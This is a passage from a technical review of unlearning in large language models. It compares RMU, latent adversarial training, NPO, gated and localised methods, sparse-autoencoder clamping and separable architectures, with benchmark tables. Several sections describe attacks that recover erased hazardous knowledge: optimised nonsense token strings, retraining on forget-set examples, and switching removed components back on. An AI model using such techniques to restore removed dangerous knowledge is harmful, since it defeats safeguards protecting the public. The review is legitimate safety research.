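Here RMU with LAT did worse than RMU alone, both before and after the tampering attacks. The attacks added 31 points to one and 32 to the other, so LAT gave no visible protection. Unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain this, because several of the researchers had also worked on the LAT papers. Che and colleagues saved eight versions of each model during training and reported the one that best balanced unlearning and general ability. For LAT, this may have been a version that had unlearned less. Even so, the advantage measured on Zephyr did not carry over to a different model with different settings.

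The unlearning method that LAT is added to may also matter. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, count RMU with LAT among the methods that displace representations. They found that these methods, as a group, better withstand later fine-tuning on an unrelated task, while methods that drive the model's output probabilities away from the original ones better withstand retraining on part of the forget set.

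### Adding the opponent to output-based methods

Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2025) started from methods of that second kind in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*. They first unlearned facts about famous people from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then attacked the model by optimising short strings of nonsense tokens that made it give the old answer when appended to a question. The strings raised the score on forgotten facts by up to 15 points. Strings optimised on the original model worked almost as well as those optimised on the unlearned one, so an attacker would not need access to the unlearned model's weights.

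Latent Adversarial Unlearning is a defence based on the idea that any string that brings back forgotten text must do so by changing the model's representations somewhere. Training against changed representations should therefore also protect against strings that nobody has tried yet. The procedure adds a single perturbation of limited length after layer 4, optimises it for six steps to bring back the forgotten text, and then updates the weights with the perturbation in place. It works with gradient ascent and with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a related method that pushes less hard on a text the further the text's probability falls below its value in the original model.

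They tested it on ten of the real people in RWKU, which also includes questions about neighbouring facts that the model should keep. After unlearning J.K. Rowling, for example, a model should still be able to name Harry Potter's best friends. The scores measure the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. All methods in this table also penalise changes to the model's predictions on retained text.

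| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Facts to forget | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 66.1 | 75.5 |
| Gradient ascent with opponent | 54.0 | 69.9 |
| NPO | 45.4 | 77.6 |
| NPO with opponent | 19.5 | 69.4 |

Adding the opponent more than halved the target information left after NPO, and scores on tests of reasoning, truthfulness and fluency hardly changed. NPO alone had removed 31.5 points of the target and 10.0 points of the neighbouring facts, a ratio of 3.2 to 1. The opponent removed another 25.9 and 8.2 points, which is the same ratio, so stronger NPO alone might have done as well on these two measures. Gradient ascent got a better ratio with the opponent than without it. But with no penalty for changing retained text, adding the opponent to gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered the score on neighbouring facts from 41.4 to 24.3, compared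 with 72.0 in the original model.

The nonsense strings are a better test of what the opponent contributes. They raised the scores of models trained with plain NPO by nearly twice as much as the scores of models trained with the opponent. Strings optimised on the original model had little effect on the models trained with the opponent. Training had used no nonsense strings, so the protection carried over from perturbed representations to real inputs, as Yuan and colleagues had hoped.

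They also varied which layer was perturbed and the number of inner steps in the search. Perturbing early layers worked best, while perturbing deep layers gave results close to those of plain NPO. The method did not work at layer 0, where the perturbation changes the token embeddings. They suggest that changing all the embeddings rewrites the whole question, while an adversarial string only adds to it. An intermediate number of inner steps led to the most forgetting. Even a small random perturbation, with no optimisation, led to more forgetting than plain NPO, so some of the benefit comes from training with noise and only the rest from searching for a worst case.

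### Waiting until training has settled

Unlearning is disruptive, so the model's weights change quickly early in training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore wait until the model has stabilized before introducing adversarial perturbations. They call their method adversarial gating training with adaptive orthogonality (*AGTAO*).

The first pass through the data uses no perturbation. When it ends, the procedure measures the length of the gradient of the unlearning loss and sets a threshold at 60% of it. After that, the inner loop runs its attack only at steps where the gradient is shorter than the threshold. If the length was 10 at the end of the first pass, the threshold is 6, so a step with a gradient of length 8 is ordinary unlearning and a step with a gradient of length 5 includes an attack. The attack takes four steps of projected gradient descent at layer 10 of a 7-billion-parameter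 model, and limits the size of each coordinate of the perturbation instead of its overall length.

The second part of the method deals with conflict between forgetting and retaining. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the forget loss and $g_r$ that of the retain loss. When they point in opposing directions, the method adds a penalty of

$$\frac{1-\cos(g_f,g_r)}{2}.$$

The penalty is 0.75 when the cosine between the gradients is −0.5, and zero when the gradients are perpendicular or agree. It pushes training toward weights where forgetting does not undo what the model needs to perform well on the retain set.

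Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU's invented authors. One of their measures averages four signs that a model still contains information from the forget set, such as the probability it gives to the right answers. Another, model utility, combines the model's accuracy on retained authors, real authors and general facts.

| Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU | Remaining knowledge | Model utility | Fluency |
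|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| LAT | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Gated method | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Gated method, no opponent | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Gated method, opponent always on | 0.60 | — | 0.75 |
| Gated method, no penalty for conflict | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

The gated method has the lowest score for remaining knowledge and keeps the utility of the original model, a combination no other method here achieves. However, its score of 0.01 is too low. A model that has never seen the forget set scores 0.29, so an observer could tell that something had been erased. A statistical test confirms that the two models respond differently. The logarithm of its p-value is −9.43 for the gated method, −12.50 for LAT and −14.20 for RMU, where 0 would mean no detectable difference. The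 gated method comes closest to matching a model that never saw the forget set, but is still far from it.

The last three rows of the table show experiments that each leave out one part. Without the penalty, the model forgot about as much but lost a third of its utility and most of its fluency. With the opponent on from the start, it forgot much less. Without any opponent, it unexpectedly scored 0.94, slightly more than before unlearning. A well-known method with a very similar forget loss reached 0.20 in the same study, so the comparison doesn't show that an opponent is necessary for forgetting. More likely, the penalty or the other settings blocked unlearning when the opponent was missing.

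On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, the gated method lowered Zephyr's accuracy from 44.0% to 25.3%, while its MMLU accuracy stayed at 58%. On MMLU's computer security questions, which are close to the forget set, accuracy fell from 65% to 45% with RMU and to 46% with LAT, but was 68% with the gated method. When Li, Zhang and colleagues retrained the TOFU models on the forget set, the gated model relearned it more slowly than those trained with RMU or LAT. Their version of LAT combines adversarial perturbations with gradient ascent, so none of these comparisons tests RMU and LAT together.

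They also compared the perturbations with vectors for names from the forget set and the retain set. The cosine similarity was above 0.6 for names from the forget set and close to zero for the others. This supports the idea that the inner loop restores the erased subject and doesn't simply add noise. They found that perturbing layer 10 worked best, and suggest that the model begins to assemble meaning there. Yuan and colleagues had chosen layer 4 for models of similar size, so the best layer seems to depend on the method and the data.

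All of these methods take more computation than plain unlearning. Four inner steps and one update need about five times as many passes through the network as an update alone, although the gate reduces this by skipping some attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation but give no figure for it. In the jailbreak experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, training with LAT and embedding perturbations took nine times as many passes as refusal training alone. None of the experiments with LAT or its descendants used a language model with more than about 8 billion parameters.

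### An opponent that leaves other knowledge alone

In all of these methods, the perturbation may disturb anything as long as it stays within its budget. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) restricts it further. The opponent here changes the weights instead of the representations, and it may use only changes that leave the retain loss the same to a first approximation. With $g_f$ and $g_r$ now standing for the gradients of the forget and retain objectives at the current weights, it solves

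$$\max_{\delta}\; g_f^{\top}\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho,\;\; g_r^{\top}\delta=0 .$$

The opponent can compute its best permitted perturbation directly, by removing the part of $g_f$ that lies along $g_r$ and rescaling what remains to length $\rho$. For example, if $g_f=(3,4)$, $g_r=(1,0)$ and $\rho=1$, an unrestricted opponent would choose $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which changes the forget objective by 5 and the retain objective by 0.6. The restricted opponent chooses $(0,1)$, which changes the forget objective by 4, a fifth less, and leaves the retain objective unchanged. If the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, the restriction barely weakens the opponent. If they are nearly parallel, hardly any permitted change affects the forget set, so the opponent can no longer test whether the forgetting will hold.

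## Whether a perturbation can be confined to one part of activation space

An adversary that must leave the retain loss unchanged can succeed only if some perturbations affect the forget set and little else. Proposals to erase information from "one sector" of activation space also require this, and they assume that editing a small part of the space changes only a small part of the model's behavior.

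### Four kinds of locality

An edit can be local in its direction, its layer, its input or its effect on the output.

| Locality of | What it requires | How other answers can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The edit moves the vector along only a few directions | Other features overlap with those directions |
| Layer | The edit acts at one layer only | Every later layer receives the changed vector |
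| Input | The edit acts on certain texts only | Harmless texts can resemble the targeted ones |
| Effect on output | The model's answers change only on the erased subject | They can't, by definition |

Developers want an edit to have a local effect on the output, but they can directly control only its direction, layer and input. An edit that is narrow in all three can still have broad effects. Suppose an edit is meant to erase the birthplace of the invented novelist Nora Pell, Valparaíso, by deleting a single direction after layer 8 in texts about her. If that direction also represents "South America", and layer 12 uses it to work out which language Pell wrote in, the model loses the language too. In practice, edits can also affect inputs they were not meant to change. RMU should displace activations only on hazardous text, but it also damaged the model's knowledge of introductory virology.

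### The case for confinement

The argument that erasure can stay in one part of activation space has three premises:

1. Networks store concepts as directions, so deleting a direction deletes the concept.
2. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular, so deleting one hardly affects the others.
3. Later layers read only some directions, so an edit can avoid the ones that other computations need.

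Each premise is partly true. Only some concepts have a direction in activation space. Even for those that do, erasure works only if the model has no other way to get the same information.

### Switching off a single feature

Sparse autoencoders can be used to test this, because they rebuild an activation as a sum of fixed directions, one per active feature. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used such features to erase hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. Wherever a chosen feature was active, they changed its activation from $a$ to a fixed value $-c$. This adds $-(a+c)\,d$ to the residual stream, where $d$ is the feature's direction.

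The tests used only WMDP biology questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This filter excluded lucky guesses, but it left only 172 of 1,273 questions for the first model, Gemma-2B.

One feature in the middle of Gemma-2B responds to text about natural selection, mutation and fitness. Farrell and colleagues tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When they set the feature to zero, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. That probability began to fall when they set the feature between −10 and −15. At about −20, the model gave one particular wrong answer a probability above 99%. This value is almost twice the size of the feature's highest activation on the WMDP questions, 10.88, and has the opposite sign. Values as low as −30 did not harm performance on unrelated MMLU questions.

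If this direction had been the model's only source for the answer, setting the activation along it to zero would have been enough. The model must have had other cues, which the edit overrode. Its confident wrong answer also suggests more that the edit steered it than that it no longer knew the answer, although it got 5 of the 24 orders right, close to the 6 expected from guessing. With other features and questions, the edit made the model fail on between 2 and all 24 orders.

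A single feature covers only a few questions. To erase more of the subject from Gemma-2-2B, Farrell and colleagues chose 10, 20 or 50 features that were active on at most 1% of the tokens in Wikitext but often active on hazardous biology papers. Editing these features could lower WMDP accuracy as much as RMU did. It reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but raised the loss on ordinary web text less.

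A control experiment separated the effects of the direction and the trigger. The chosen feature still determined when to intervene, but the edit pushed along the direction of a randomly selected feature. On Gemma-2-2B, this erased much less and did more damage, so the direction mattered. On Gemma-2B, random directions worked about as well as the real ones. The edit worked on that model because it detected biology text, and almost any large disturbance would have worked, as with RMU's random target.

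*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports a more favourable result, but its comparison with RMU is uneven. The researchers chose features by comparing hazardous biology with ordinary biology, but trained RMU with Wikitext as the retain set, which they note may have led RMU to treat biology in general as dangerous. They also note that training and labelling a sparse autoencoder is slow and expensive, and that anyone with the model's weights can remove the edit.

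### The arithmetic of overlap

The premise that most directions are nearly perpendicular is correct for random directions. In $d$ dimensions, the squared cosine between two random directions averages $1/d$. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine is therefore about $1/64$, or 0.016. Deleting $k$ random directions removes on average

$$\frac{k}{d}$$

of the squared length of an unrelated feature. For 10 directions out of 4,096, that is 0.24%, which is negligible. It stops being negligible when an eraser deletes many directions. INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase parts of speech, which would cost a random feature 47% of its squared length.

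Related features are a different matter. Suppose the erased direction $u$ has a cosine of 0.3 with another feature's direction $w$, and both have length one. Deleting $u$ turns $w$ into $w-0.3u$. A later layer that measures the feature along $w$ now gets

$$w^\top(w-0.3u)=1-0.3^2=0.91,$$

a drop of 9%. Deleting random directions would do the same harm only after about 370 of them.

The drop can be much larger when both features are present. If the representation is $h=3u+w$, the readout along $w$ is $0.9+1=1.9$ before the edit. Deleting everything along $u$ leaves $w-0.3u$, and the readout falls to 0.91, less than half its original value. Of the 0.99 lost, 0.9 was interference from $u$. It carried no information about $w$, but the later layer had adapted during training to vectors that contained it.

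Features must overlap in superposition, when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are almost perpendicular. If 100,000 features point in random directions, each pair overlaps very little, yet the squared cosines between one feature and all the others add up to about 24. The network still works because only a few features are active at a time. If 100 others are active with strength 1, they disturb the readout of a given feature by about $\sqrt{100/4096}\approx 0.16$. Deleting one feature slightly affects nearly every other feature.

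### Directions that subjects share

Features in real networks do not lie in random directions. A network uses features for viruses, cells and English grammar to process both a text on making a virus more dangerous and a text on vaccines, and an edit aimed at the dangerous text can easily alter these shared features.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) measured how much hazardous text and retain-set text overlap in activation space. Sondej and colleagues computed the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on hazardous biology text. These components are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. The top 50 accounted for 36.4% of the variation on retain-set text, whereas 50 random directions out of 4,096 would account for about 1.2%. When the researchers translated the top components into words, they got general terms such as "virus" and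 "outbreaks", along with "the" and "in". Lower components responded to specialised content, such as a laboratory technique for rebuilding viruses.

They conclude that an eraser should avoid the top components. In their measurements, activations on the forget set varied about four times as much as those on the retain set along the top components, but only about 1.3 times as much along the bottom ones. By that measure the top components are more typical of the forget set, so the variance figures do not settle whether an eraser should avoid them. The better evidence comes from edits that avoid the top components.

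Such edits filter the update to the weights. When training changes a weight matrix $W$ in an MLP layer, the change is a sum over tokens,

$$\Delta W=\sum_t g_t\,a_t^\top ,$$

where $a_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient at its output, with the step size included. For some other text with input $x$, the layer's output changes by $\sum_t g_t\,(a_t^\top x)$. The edit therefore affects a text in proportion to how much its input resembles the inputs from the forget set.

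A forget-set input might be $a=(10,1)$, where the first number represents content common to most text and the second represents content specific to the dangerous subject. An ordinary text might be $x=(10,0)$. The edit acts on the forget text with strength $a^\top a=101$ and on the ordinary text with strength $a^\top x=100$, so it hardly distinguishes them. Removing the common part from the update changes $a$ to $(0,1)$, and the strengths become 1 and 0. The edit is weaker, but training can take a larger step without affecting the ordinary text.

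In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) apply this filter to both $a_t$ and $g_t$. They assume that whatever is common across many training texts is irrelevant to the fact they want to remove.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, combined the filter with RMU on Llama-3.1-8B. They also tried a different restriction, removing the dominant components from the representation before computing RMU's loss, without filtering the update. The table gives percentage accuracy on three forget sets (the third contains questions about the years of historical events), each followed by the edited model's MMLU score.

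| Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | MMLU | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Years | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.0 | 65.1 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 45.5 | 28.7 | 52.8 | 33.0 | 56.8 |
| RMU, restricted loss | 28.0 | 46.5 | 28.8 | 49.3 | 30.8 | 52.0 |
| RMU, filtered update | 27.9 | 63.7 | 28.0 | 64.1 | 30.7 | 57.1 |

Filtering the update removed almost all the damage in biology and cybersecurity, with about the same amount of forgetting, but it hardly helped with years. RMU's 20-point loss in biology is unusually large, and similar to the 22 points Gandikota and colleagues recorded on another Llama model, so poor settings may exaggerate the benefit of filtering.

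Restricting the loss did not prevent the damage, even though it confines the edit to part of activation space more literally than the other restrictions do. Xiao and colleagues note that training must backpropagate the loss to the weights, and the resulting update need not stay within the chosen directions. The formula for $\Delta W$ gives a likely reason. The loss restricts the direction in which the representation should move, but $a_t$ still contains everything that forget-set text shares with ordinary text, so the changed weights affect both.

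RepSelect uses a similar filter but reduces the dominant components instead of deleting them. Sondej and colleagues stopped every method once its predictions on Wikipedia text had changed by a fixed small amount. Within that limit, RMU and RepSelect without its filter hardly reduced the probability of hazardous biology answers on Llama. With the filter, RepSelect reduced it greatly, and MMLU accuracy stayed within 1–2% of the original. An edit to an ordinary model can therefore be confined to some extent, at least for narrow sets of facts. The biology forget set contained 567 short texts, which cover far less than the whole subject.

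### What later layers do with a change

The remaining premise concerns what happens after the edit. If $F$ stands for all later layers and $\delta$ is a small perturbation, then

$$F(h+\delta)\approx F(h)+J\delta ,$$

where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$ at $h$. An edit has no effect on the output, to a first approximation, if $J\delta=0$. For a clean erasure, $J\delta$ would have to be large for questions about the erased subject and close to zero for all others.

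Whether a direction affects later layers depends on the text, because $J$ changes with $h$. Suppose a later layer multiplies two coordinates, so that $F(h)=h_1h_2$. Adding 1 to the first coordinate changes nothing when $h=(4,0)$, but it raises the output from 12 to 15 when $h=(4,3)$. Attention layers contain products of this kind. A direction can therefore look unused in a test on one set of texts even though it affects the output on others.

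Residual connections also spread an edit across layers. A block adds its result to the stream, so it passes on $\delta$ itself together with its own reaction, $J_1\delta$. After a second block the total change is

$$\delta+J_1\delta+J_2\delta+J_2J_1\delta .$$

An edit at layer 8 reaches layer 30 directly and through every combination of blocks in between.

The approximation breaks down for large perturbations, such as those made by RMU or by setting a feature to a strongly negative value. Transformers rescale the residual vector to a standard length before passing it to each layer. If an edit adds a perpendicular vector ten times as long as the original, the rescaling shrinks every original feature to about a tenth of its former size, even though none of them overlaps with the added direction.

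Belrose and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much a network's later computation depends on a few directions. In *LEACE*, they removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the edits in order from the first layer to the last. Each edit changes the vectors that reach the next layer, so edits fitted separately on the original model might miss some of the information when applied together.

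For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions at every layer. They also tested SAL, an older method that defeats linear probes as completely as LEACE but makes larger changes. The table shows the prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. A predictor that uses only token frequencies scores 2.90 on the text used for LLaMA and 2.66 on the text used for Pythia.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL |
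|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Deleting random directions barely increased the loss, especially in the larger models, as expected from the overlap calculation. Deleting the same number of directions that carry part-of-speech information more than doubled the loss in every model. Three of the four Pythia models then predicted text worse than token frequencies alone would.

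Some of this loss is unavoidable, because predicting the next word depends partly on whether a noun or a verb should come next. But SAL and LEACE both remove all linear information about parts of speech, and on LLaMA 7B SAL added 2.55 bits to the loss while LEACE added only 1.04. At least 1.5 of SAL's bits therefore came from damage to other information. The comparison doesn't show how much of LEACE's increase had the same cause. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts, where a large rise in the loss on general text would be a clearer sign of such damage.

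Erasing part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time had little effect on the model's predictions up to layer 8 and the most effect at layer 11, although previous work had found that probes predict parts of speech best from earlier layers. How well a probe works at a layer may therefore be a poor indicator of how much an edit there will change the model's predictions.

### Choosing where to edit

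Interpretability research might locate a fact well enough to edit it precisely. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of choosing which weights to fine-tune. They trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes.

Causal tracing, a common technique, selects the parts of the network that most affect the final answer. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the MLP layers that add the athlete's sport to the residual stream. They trained probes and noted where probe accuracy rose sharply. For Nora Pell, their approach would edit the layer that adds "Valparaíso", while causal tracing might pick a later layer that only copies it to the output. They also tried editing randomly chosen parts of the model and editing the whole model.

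Editing the lookup layers changed the model's knowledge more thoroughly. On multiple-choice questions, a format not used in training, these models gave the new sport more often than models edited any other way, by more than 40%. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes. Models edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers about the other half, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. Edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than training the whole model.

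Knowing where the model looks up a fact helped more with erasing it thoroughly than with leaving other facts unchanged. On a second set of facts, the other edits changed answers about similar but unrelated facts only slightly more often. When the task was to change the sport of every basketball player at once, most choices of weights performed about equally well.

These comparisons can't show whether an edit reached the right weights, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore put facts in known places. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, split into six groups. Text about each group could update only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the weights, while ordinary text updated all of them. After unlearning three of the groups, they measured how well the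 changes to the weights matched the facts' locations. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect match.

For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515. Two of the methods first locate the knowledge, but they did no better than the third, SimNPO, a variant of NPO. SimNPO made the model forget very well by ordinary tests, but it changed weights almost indiscriminately. Boglioni and colleagues then specified which weights a simple gradient method should edit. With this method, the model forgot about as well as with SimNPO, lost less general ability, and leaked the fewest addresses after further training.

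The test is hard for methods that look for knowledge in particular layers, because the researchers scattered the facts at random across nearly all the layers. However, scores did not improve when they considered only the parts that each method could edit. The success of the informed method shows that knowing a fact's location helps, but Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in very localised form.

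Tian and Zhou (2026), in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, combine localisation with an adversarial perturbation. Their method, ALMPU, first selects attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. It multiplies each head's output $z$ by adjustable factors,

$$z\leftarrow(1+A)\odot z ,$$

and trains only these factors to make forget-set text more probable, with a penalty that keeps most of them near zero. The heads whose factors grow largest count as the most important for the subject. In Zephyr-7B, they were concentrated in layers 5 to 9.

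ALMPU then alternates between two steps. One updates the weights with RMU's loss. The other keeps the weights fixed and optimises a perturbation at the selected heads to restore the model's original predictions on forget-set text. As Tian and Zhou describe it, the weight update does not involve the perturbation, so it is unclear how the perturbation makes the weights more robust.

To test the choice of heads, they instead perturbed random heads from the layer that RMU uses. The table shows their scores converted to accuracy on hazardous biology, where the original model gets 64.6%.

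| Perturbed heads | After unlearning | After retraining on 25 examples | After 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 29.9 | 46.6 | 57.8 |
| Random 25% | 30.8 | 54.9 | 61.8 |
| Random 50% | 32.2 | 51.1 | 59.9 |
| Random 75% | 35.7 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| All | 36.1 | 45.2 | 56.9 |

Perturbing only selected heads gave the lowest accuracy before retraining, but perturbing all heads gave slightly lower accuracy afterwards. Selection therefore helped somewhat, but most of the knowledge returned after retraining in both cases. Tian and Zhou report no score for general ability after the edit, so their results do not show whether selecting heads confines the damage.

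### Models built for removal

If shared features cause much of the damage, unlearning should be easier in models with fewer of them. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by varying the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods fixed. They trained six small models on Wikipedia and reserved a few attention heads and MLP units in each for biology. For a fraction of training, biology articles could update only these reserved components, and a share of the other articles were processed with these components switched off. This fraction ranged from none of the training in one model to all of it in another.

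The longer this training lasted, the further apart the representations of biology and other text became. Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology from every model, without giving the unlearning methods any information about the reserved parts. At the same level of forgetting, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on other text as the ordinary model, both with RMU and with a form of gradient ascent. With a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, the loss was only 1.3 times smaller, and the differences were within the margin of error. This is the most direct evidence that entanglement makes unlearning more harmful, although the training may have changed other properties besides separation, and the models had only 254 million parameters.

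*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) takes separation much further. In each MLP layer of the model, 500 neurons are active for every text, and another 8,000 form a pool of "sinks". Each Wikipedia article activates its own fixed set of 100 sinks, which a random-number generator picks using the article's title as the seed. Developers can make the model forget an article by no longer activating its sinks.

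Training determines which facts the sinks store, without anyone specifying them. The shared neurons receive updates from every article, so the other articles constantly disturb what they learn from any one. An article's sinks are disturbed much less and learn its peculiar facts first. Once the sinks predict those facts well, little error remains for the shared neurons to learn from, and the shared neurons keep what many articles have in common.

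Ghosal and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on about 6 million articles. To test forgetting, they replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar other article. The model lost facts that appeared only in the target article, kept facts that other articles also contained, and closely matched a model trained without the article. Gradient ascent and NPO, applied to the target article, degraded the shared facts about as fast as the ones unique to the article. On four standard benchmarks, the separable design averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary transformer of the same size. In a second experiment, on the Harry Potter books, the model without the books' sinks relearned them at about the same rate as a model that had never seen them, while NPO's effect disappeared within 10 training steps.

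With 6 million articles and 100 sinks per article, each sink is shared by about 75,000 articles. Any two articles have only 1.25 sinks in common on average, so switching off one article's sinks leaves any other article's almost untouched. This is a form of superposition, but with a record of which neurons belong to which article.

The record also creates a weakness. The experiments switched selections off without deleting anything, so someone who has the weights and knows an article's title could switch its sinks back on. Developers can delete the sinks instead, but deleting those of 100 articles would remove about 72% of the pool and damage the sinks of millions of other articles. The method also works only for sources that the developers defined before training, so a fact that appears in many articles has no selection of its own to switch off.

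These models show that a network can learn from all its data together and still keep particular sources removable, at least at this size. They do not show that an ordinary network has a comparable structure. Their precision depends on knowing which neurons store which information, and the LACUNA results suggest that current methods could not locate facts in an ordinary network even if those facts had their own weights. The experiment of Wybitul and colleagues also implies that part of the damage comes from how the model was trained, so better tuning of the unlearning method may not remove it. Filtered updates show that another part is avoidable. The realistic aim for an ordinary model is an edit that spares most shared features, though the knowledge closest to what it erases will be most at risk.

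## Damage to what the model was meant to keep

A good average on a general benchmark can hide damage to subjects close to the erased one, as RMU's losses in virology and computer security showed. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compares a model's answers before and after unlearning on retain-set examples at different distances from the forget set in activation space. The answers worsened most on the nearest examples.

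The average also doesn't capture damage that appears only when a question mixes content the model should forget with content it should keep. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested forgetting and retention on separate sets of questions. A model can pass both tests by learning to tell the sets apart, but people don't separate their questions this way. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is an ordinary medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential weapon.

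Retain-robustness is how well an edited model answers ordinary questions that happen to contain words from the forget set. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and reported the most detailed experiments on it.

### One wrong option replaced

Thaker and colleagues devised the basic test, which replaces one randomly chosen wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the virus might have been a correct answer. The change should make the questions slightly easier, because the right option remains and a virus is an obviously wrong answer to a question about algebra, for example. For the original Zephyr-7B it generally did. After RMU, accuracy across MMLU dropped by about 28 points, to near chance. After RMU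 with LAT, the model did worse than chance in every category they report.

Dang and colleagues ran the same test on nine unlearning methods. Three of them displace representations: RMU, Adaptive RMU, and a variant called RSV that adds a random vector to the original representation instead of replacing it. The other six are preference-based methods, which treat forget-set text as answers the model should avoid. NPO and SimNPO only push the model away from that text, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) also trains it to prefer replies such as "I don't know". Each of these three has two versions, which penalise changed predictions on the retain set using either squared error (MSE) or Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

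| Zephyr-7B | MMLU | MMLU with the swapped option | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 19.0% |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 30.2% |
| RSV | 56.6 | 48.8 | 20.8% |
| NPO + KL | 55.8 | 29.4 | 50.9% |
| NPO + MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 | 27.8% |
| DPO + KL | 53.7 | 40.8 | 31.8% |
| DPO + MSE | 53.5 | 24.9 | 58.4% |
| SimNPO + KL | 55.9 | 33.3 | 44.4% |
| SimNPO + MSE | 55.9 | 31.2 | 47.9% |

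On ordinary MMLU, every method stays within 5 points of the original model. With the swapped option, the losses average 23.3% for the representation methods and 43.3% for the preference-based ones. These figures are easy to misread as percentage points, but they are shares of the original model's accuracy:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}}}.$$

For DPO with squared error, this is $(59.8-24.9)/59.8$, or 58.4%, which amounts to 34.9 points. In points, the averages are about 13 and 26. (The reported percentages for the representation methods don't quite match the accuracies in the table. RMU's 47.3 implies a loss of 20.9%, so the figures may come from different runs.)

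Dang and colleagues conclude that representation methods are consistently more robust than preference-based ones, but their results on other models are less clear. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy with the swapped option was 34.4% after RMU and 26.2% after NPO with KL. On Mistral-7B the order was reversed, with 27.2% for RMU and 31.4% for NPO.

Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite on Zephyr. They replaced a wrong option with a random keyword from a long list drawn from the forget set, rather than always using the same term. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB hardly changed, and some versions improved slightly. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods make the keywords improbable, which makes the planted option easier to rule out. That can't be the whole explanation, because NPO makes forget-set text improbable in the other experiment too. The studies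 also differed in the choice of keyword, the strength of the unlearning and the penalties, and nobody has tested which of these matters. The evidence that RMU is fragile is therefore stronger than the evidence about NPO, although RMU's loss on the same model ranges from about 10 to 28 points.

### Forget-set words as triggers

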